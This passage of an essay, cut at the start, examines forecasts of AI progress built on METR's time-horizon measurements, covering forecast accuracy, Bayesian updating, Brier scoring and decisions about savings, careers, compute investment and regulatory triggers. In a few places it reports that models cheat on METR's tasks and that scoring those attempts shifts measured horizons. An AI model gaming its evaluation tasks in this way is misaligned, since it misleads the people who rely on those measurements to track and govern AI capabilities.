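Forecasts that assumed growth would depart from a steady exponential did worst. The superexponential line was three doublings too high within nine months. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid implied a ceiling of under four hours, which Opus 4.6 passed in the month their paper was published. A steady exponential with a doubling time of roughly four months was more accurate than both. This is decent evidence for using an exponential to forecast a year or so ahead, but weak evidence about 2030, because the curves differ most over long periods.

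The forecasts also erred in both directions. People who expected very fast progress in 2025 overestimated AI's abilities. After that disappointment, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project moved their dates later, but progress in early 2026 was faster than they expected. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt had forecast that AI research would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. Cotra's March revision, which followed a surprise from a single model, looks too high.

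These forecasters may be putting too much weight on the last few months. Noise in a new measurement can make the trend look slower or faster even if the underlying rate hasn't changed. The evidence is limited, because there are few forecasts and the people who made them read and advise one another. But someone who had kept to a four-month doubling time from early 2025 would have revised their forecast less often and made smaller errors.

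Some forecasts of the metric can't be scored without rules agreed in advance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a forecast of 15 to 40 hours would have been too high if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and too low if it discarded them or counted them as successes. METR (2026) believes that the instructions in its scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them could change the outcome.

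### A right number and a wrong event

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected METR's horizon to double every 4 to 4.5 months. Extending Opus 4.6's 12 hours at those rates gives 52 to 62 hours in November, within about two-thirds of a doubling of the reported horizon of a working week. That is a good forecast by the standards of this field. Yet the project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up in AI research that METR estimated in the same month. The model's August version used other inputs as well as time horizons, but knowing the horizon was clearly not enough to work out how much AI was helping researchers.

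A correct forecast of the time horizon can add little confidence to a forecast of its effects. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the time horizon will reach one working year by 2029, and thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI with that horizon could replace a company's programmers. Ignoring other routes, the chance of replacement by 2029 is 36%. If the horizon does reach one working year by then, the chance rises only to 40%, because most of the doubt was about whether such an AI could replace the programmers.

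Greenblatt has reported making a mistake of this kind. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the factor at about 20 and wrote that one well above 100 was plausible. Even with the right value for METR's horizon, he would have underestimated the horizon on these tasks by more than two doublings.

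He also thought that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was only 2 or 3 times shorter than METR's, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. Naam later put the factor at 33 to 41 for an 80% success rate. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, but someone converting METR's hours into useful work at an AI company would get very different forecasts depending on which one they used. Naam grants that the forecasters he criticises have often been "stunningly accurate", but he disputes what their accurate numbers represent.

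### The same graph, different dates

Forecasters who agree about METR's data can still disagree by decades about AGI. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland worked at the same organisation and ran the same model, but their medians for an Automated Coder were 26 months apart and their 90th percentiles were 40 years apart. These differences came from parameters that METR's data can't determine and from how much each of them trusted the model.

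Sarma and colleagues find that, across the field, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they agree on definitions. Different definitions widen the range further. In the large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

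The survey's dates have also been unstable. Compared with a survey a year before, its median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier, and its median date for full automation was 48 years earlier. On Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and can later see how well they did, estimates for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030. Sarma and colleagues take the common direction of these changes seriously, but they point out that the field lacks resolved AGI forecasts that could show whose probabilities to trust.

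People alarmed by the same evidence still disagree about timing. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would cause very many deaths or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones reports that most people who fear such outcomes thought they were more likely a few years away.

An individual forecaster's dates can also change. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader first placed his dates close to Kokotajlo's for one milestone and Lifland's for another. After looking at his numbers more carefully, he moved towards slightly later dates and added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. METR hadn't published any new measurement between his two comments.

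## Stating the uncertainty and deciding what to do

A forecaster whose dates keep moving can still be useful by giving probabilities for an event that other people can check. Readers can't tell from a single date how surprised the forecaster would be if the event came two years later.

### Naming the quantity

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, projects that if the trend continued, AI would in 2028 be able to do tasks that take a person a week, followed by month-long tasks in 2029 and year-long ones in 2031. Those dates follow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon and a seven-month doubling time if a week means 168 hours. If a week means 40 working hours, and months and years are also counted in working hours, every date comes about a year earlier. By November 2026 the best models could reportedly finish tasks of about a working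 week. The first prediction had therefore come true more than a year early if a week means 40 hours, but was still open if it means 168.

The forecast also needs a success rate. Barry's March note for METR gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* the steepness of the success curve:

$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/b}$$

For Claude Opus 4.5, the first published time horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% imply that *b* is about 0.58. On a curve that flat, a model with an 80% horizon of one working month (167 hours) would have a 50% horizon of nearly 1,800 hours. That is 3.4 doublings longer, or another year at 3.6 months per doubling.

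The version of the measurement matters too. METR wrote that its January task suite probably reflects "a slightly different underlying trend" from the old one, and accepted this in exchange for better tasks. Even careful readers can use an outdated number. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, reported a time horizon of more than 14 hours for Anthropic's February model, two weeks after METR had corrected the mistake in its fitting program. The corrected value is about 12 hours.

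A forecaster should also say what happens if METR never publishes a usable number, since a model may reach a 167-hour horizon before anyone can measure it. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expects tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time as they get longer. The commenter also expects the results to become less valid, because most tasks that take people more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained.

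### What one of METR's authors stands by

Most of Thomas Kwa's January 2026 note for METR lists things that people shouldn't conclude from the graph, but it ends with the conclusions he still accepts. He thinks horizons that span several orders of magnitude are enough to estimate how fast AI is improving at software and research tasks. For him, the most important results were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the 2030 date when that trend reaches one working month, not the exact horizon of any particular model. He sees little reason to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

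His reason is that errors at one end barely change the slope of a line this long. He isn't concerned about whether GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. A line drawn from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 5.4 months in the first case and 6.5 months in the second, and a line fitted through all the models would change less.

This argument holds much better for the long-run slope than for the recent one. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The 2030 date is also less certain than the slope used to project it. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the same slope reaches a working month in February 2028, because the models of 2025 and early 2026 had risen above the long-run line.

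Kwa also warns against converting time horizons directly into labour savings. A better model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

### A mixture of three futures

Suppose a forecaster in November 2026 wants to predict when METR's 50% horizon will reach 167 hours. She gives a 45% probability to the fast trend, in which the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 167 hours in March 2027. She gives 35% to the slow trend since 2019, which reaches it in February 2028, and 20% to a stall that lasts until at least 2030. I invented these weights for the example, but no formula produces real ones either, and a forecaster should say that hers are judgements.

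If each trend has one date, the probability of having reached the threshold rises to 45% in March 2027 and to 80% in February 2028. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is February 2028. The 90th percentile has no date before 2030, because the stall has the remaining 20% of the probability. Moving ten percentage points from the slow trend to the fast one raises the fast trend to 55% and moves the median eleven months earlier, to March 2027.

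That jump is partly an artefact of the single dates, which leave an empty gap between the two trends. The fitted numbers are uncertain as well, so each date should be a range. The table shows both versions, using bell curves with a standard deviation of two months for the fast trend and five for the slow one:

| | Single dates, 45/35/20 | Ranges, 45/35/20 | Single dates, 55/25/20 | Ranges, 55/25/20 |
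|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2027 | 45% | 58% | 55% | 65% |
| Chance by the end of 2028 | 80% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Median | February 2028 | September 2027 | March 2027 | late May 2027 |
| 90th percentile | none before 2030 | none before 2030 | none before 2030 | none before 2030 |

When the forecast uses ranges, the same change of mind moves the median by only about three months. The chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2028 hardly changes, so someone planning for that date needn't decide which of the two trends to use.

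Testing more AI models would narrow the ranges, but careful fitting doesn't remove the uncertainty about which curve is right, which the weights express. In his critique of *AI 2027*, titotal drew six curves that all arguably fitted METR's data in mid-2025, and endorsed none of them. The fastest reached superhuman coding in mid-2026, METR's own exponential reached it in 2031 or 2035 depending on the definition, and a sigmoid with an arbitrary ceiling of 10 hours never reached it. Events since then count against both extremes, but a forecaster who picked one of the six and reported only its fitting error would have left out most of the uncertainty.

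Long tails are hard to express in a single number. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord illustrates this with Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, four years away, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord thinks almost anyone who heard "four years" would understand something like three to five. He would summarise the forecast as having no idea when it will happen, though he admits this undersells the information in it.

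### Conditions and evidence

All three futures assume that nobody pauses AI development and that no war or embargo cuts off the supply of chips. This is reasonable for studying a trend, but a planner also has to account for such interruptions. If there is a 15% chance of an interruption that rules out reaching the threshold in 2027, the 58% chance of reaching it that year falls to 49%.

The forecaster can also work out in advance what would change her mind. By the end of June 2027, the fast trend would be at about 330 hours and the slow one at about 75. Suppose a stall would leave the best models at 40 hours, and METR then publishes a measurement of 80. If measurement errors are about as large as they were for Opus 4.6, Bayes' rule, which reweights each possibility by how well it predicted the result, gives these weights:

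| | Before | After a measurement of 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fast trend | 45% | 8% |
| Slow trend | 35% | 70% |
| Stall | 20% | 22% |

One such result would nearly rule out the fast trend, but distinguishing slow progress from a stall would take another year or so of measurements.

She can now rewrite a sentence such as "AI will do a month's work by 2027, so this profession has a year left". A calibrated version would be:

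> There is about a 58% chance that, by the end of 2027, some model will have a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours on METR's November 2026 tasks, with cheating counted as failure. The chance is 79% by the end of 2028, with a 20% chance that it won't happen before 2030. These figures assume no pause and no interruption in the chip supply. A measurement near 80 hours in mid-2027 would move most of my probability to 2028.

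The rewritten forecast doesn't mention the profession. Whether a model with that horizon could replace anyone is a separate question and needs its own probability.

### Scoring it

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 80% to many events, about four-fifths of them should happen. The Brier score measures calibration together with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For a single forecast it is

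$$(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better.

Suppose three people with the same information forecast the same ten events. The information suggests that five of the events are likely and five are unlikely. Four of the likely events happen, and so does one of the unlikely ones.

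| Forecaster | Likely events | Unlikely events | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 1% | 0.20 |

The cautious forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, since half of the ten events happened, but her forecasts don't help distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. The overconfident forecaster does better than she does because his information was good. If only three of the likely events and two of the unlikely ones had happened, he would have scored 0.39, much worse than someone who said 50% every time.

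Exaggeration doesn't pay on average. If an event's true chance is *q*, the expected score of a forecast *p* is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is due to luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. For an event with a 58% chance, a forecast of 58% has an expected score of 0.24, and a forecast of 95% has an expected score of 0.38.

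A few resolved forecasts can't establish that a forecaster is calibrated. Someone whose "90%" events happen 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. AI forecasts are even weaker evidence of calibration because many of them depend on the same trend and fail together. Ten correct predictions during a year in which METR's trend held may be closer to one success than to ten.

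### Saving for a future that may not come

The most common personal question about short timelines (the expectation that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years) is about money. Elon Musk said on a podcast that people shouldn't worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years' time because it "won't matter", according to GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Says You Don’t Need To Worry About Saving for Retirement*. Many of his listeners have little to fall back on if he is wrong. Fortune cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had three months of expenses set aside.

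The Bloomberg columnist Allison Schrager replied that people save because they don't know what will happen. Her column, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), describes a future where AI is useful but disappointing. The data centres don't pay off, the stock market falls for years and governments have less tax revenue for pensions. People would need savings most in that future, and someone who trusted the trend would have prepared for it least.

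Others keep saving but want access to the money. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks told Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he wasn't putting money into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, because he thought a catastrophe was substantially likely in the longer run and didn't want his money inaccessible. Jeff Kaufman, in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), thinks this is often a mistake. Savers with a Roth 401(k) can often get their own contributions back without tax or penalty by moving them to another account, and after five years there are ways to take out some of the growth. The accounts also protect savings in bankruptcy. Someone who distrusts long-range forecasts can therefore keep most of the flexibility Hendrycks wanted without giving up the tax advantage.

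David Denkenberger proposes a compromise in *How much money should we be saving for retirement*. People would estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise save. Someone who puts the chance at 40% and would normally save $10,000 a year would save $4,000.

The rule is easy to use, but it treats savings as worthless whenever transformative AI arrives. Denkenberger mentions futures in which it arrives and governments don't provide a basic income. If savings still mattered in a quarter of the futures with transformative AI, the same person should save about $5,500. Denkenberger's rough calculations also pointed to saving somewhat more than the rule suggests, and he makes an exception for people who expect to lose their jobs to AI soon. One commenter, a computer science student, planned to buy shares in AI companies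 as insurance against automation. That could work if he picks the companies that profit.

Kaufman has also acted on short timelines. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he writes that he and his wife had given away half their income since 2014, but drew on their savings to give 81% in 2025. They believe this is a critical window for preventing a disaster, and that money given now can build organisations able to use the larger donations they expect from people who got rich in the AI boom. Although they can't take the gifts back, they can return to giving half next year.

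### Careers, study and research

titotal ended his critique by objecting to people who base life decisions on "shoddy toy models". He recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, and advises against actions that could "blow up in your face". Eli Lifland, whose model he was criticising, replied that he mostly agreed about the plans, but that nobody can tell whether a plan is robust without at least a vague idea of how likely each future is. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of a physics model before anyone could use it for such decisions.

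*The practical value of flawed models*, by Michelle Ma, argues that a person who ignores a flawed model still acts on some model, usually the unstated one that staying in their current job is right. Ma thinks most of the life changes she found people making are sensible hedges that would do no lasting damage if AI progressed slowly. Her most extreme example is a talented student who drops out to work at an AI safety non-profit, and she thinks the student will be fine either way.

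She is probably right about that student, but some of her other examples, such as a few years of reduced savings and delayed family planning, are harder to undo. A saver can resume saving, but the $10,000 they didn't invest at 35 would have grown to about $43,000 by 65 at a real return of 5% a year. Some couples who put off having children for five years will no longer be able to have them.

Ord argues for slow projects. He thinks a book takes about five years to have real impact and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He would reason similarly about a PhD, a new research field or a major career change. If a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. His median for transformative AI is 2038,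 but in August 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he couldn't rule it out within nine months. He doesn't treat the long median as permission to wait, and compares someone who does to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

This calculation leaves out one advantage of urgent work. An hour of work may achieve more now because AI safety is probably more neglected than it will be later. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* calls this kind of advantage leverage and treats it separately from probability. If the chance of transformative AI within five years is 20%, work that helps only in that case is the better choice only if it has more than four times the leverage of work that helps only if transformative AI takes longer. The essay concludes that the answer depends on the problem someone works on,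 which seems more useful than a general rule.

### Steps that can be undone

A payoff table shows why the same forecast can justify one response and not another. Suppose a programmer is deciding what to do about the possibility that AI will transform her profession within three years. She can carry on as before. She can take a reversible step, such as studying part-time for other work and building up savings she can reach easily. Or she can take an irreversible one, leaving the profession and selling her house to pay for a new career. The numbers are invented losses, in arbitrary units:

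| | AI transforms the profession | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | −40 | 0 |
| Reversible step | −10 | −5 |
| Irreversible step | 0 | −60 |

If the chance of transformation is *p*, carrying on has an expected loss of 40*p*, and the reversible step has an expected loss of 5 + 5*p*. The reversible step is better once *p* is above one in seven, or 14%. The irreversible step has an expected loss of 60 − 60*p* and becomes the best choice only when *p* is above 85%. Between those thresholds, the programmer should take the reversible step, so she can put the chance at 20% and a friend can put it at 70%, and both can still do the same thing.

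Carrying on feels safe because it loses nothing if AI disappoints (the zero in the first row), but it loses 40 if AI transforms the profession. Someone who ignores the trend is implicitly betting that *p* is below 14%.

A reversible step also lets the programmer act now and change course later. If she studies while waiting for METR's measurement in mid-2027, she may learn that the fast trend has failed and can then stop. She would lose that flexibility by selling the house today. titotal's warning applies best to the bottom row, and Ma's hedges apply mostly to the middle row.

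Ma notes that AI governance may not offer a reversible step like the one in the middle row. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might join the current administration or work in state politics now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise, and a compromise could serve neither purpose. Without the reversible step, the programmer should take the irreversible one when *p* is above 60%. That threshold depends heavily on the losses assigned to each mistake, and people usually estimate those even less carefully than the probability.

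### An investor who believes the trend

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, faces this choice when he decides how much to spend on computing power. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had a hunch AI would match "a country of geniuses" within a year or two, and very high confidence that it would within a few years. He still refused to buy computing power as if Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year.

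Amodei's company, Anthropic, had to reserve data centres one to two years ahead. Its annual revenue was running at about $10 billion at the start of 2026, so continued tenfold annual growth would bring it to $100 billion by the end of that year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue reached only $800 billion, no hedge could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027, a quarter of the commitment. Fortune (2026) also reported the argument.

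The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a country of geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars, so Amodei's caution suggested that he expected it later than he claimed. Amodei answered that he was much less sure how quickly customers would start paying than how quickly the technology would improve. He preferred to buy less computing power and risk turning customers away, because buying too little would lose a company some profit, while buying far too much could put it out of business by the following year.

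Average returns don't show this danger. Suppose an investor repeatedly stakes everything on a trend, with a 60% chance of tripling the money and a 40% chance of losing it all. Each round multiplies the expected wealth by 1.8. After five rounds, the expected wealth is 19 times the original, but there is a 92% chance that the investor has nothing. An investor who expects METR's trend to continue can buy in stages, keep enough cash to survive a two-year delay, and avoid loans that fall due before the forecast can come true.

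### A government that sets a trigger

A government might write a time horizon into law, so that a model with a 167-hour horizon triggers stricter safety rules. Measurement problems would then affect whether the rules apply to a model. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could fall well below or well above that threshold, depending on how METR scored its cheating. The law would have to specify the task suite, the success rate and the scoring rule, and name someone to update them when the tasks become too easy.

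Noise could also set off the trigger early. With errors as large as those for Opus 4.6, a model whose true horizon is 84 hours has about a 14% chance of measuring above 167 hours. With five such models and independent errors, the chance that at least one measures above that is 53%. Requiring a second measurement, preferably of a different kind, would reduce false alarms but take more time.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. The slope matters because laws take time to make. Suppose a government wants rules in force when the horizon reaches 167 hours, and needs 18 months to pass and apply them. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will double five times in those 18 months, so the government has to start when the horizon is about 5 hours. On the slow trend, it could wait until the horizon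 is 24 hours. The reported horizon had passed both levels by November 2026.

The horizon's level still matters, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to cover more than a year of progress on the fast trend. The explainer is right that it makes little difference whether the true horizon is 12 hours or 16, but that gap is less than half a doubling.

A trigger also changes what companies want from the test. Thompson cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. High scores now attract customers and investors, but a company that faces expensive rules at 167 hours would have reason to make its model look weaker.

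A staged trigger would use the same reasoning as the programmer's table. At a low threshold, the government could require companies to report their results, pay for independent tests and draft the stricter rules without applying them. Little would be lost if the trend then stalled. The government could reserve measures that are hard to undo, such as closing data centres, for a higher threshold confirmed by evidence from real work. It could also put an end date on each rule, so that the rule lapses unless legislators renew it.
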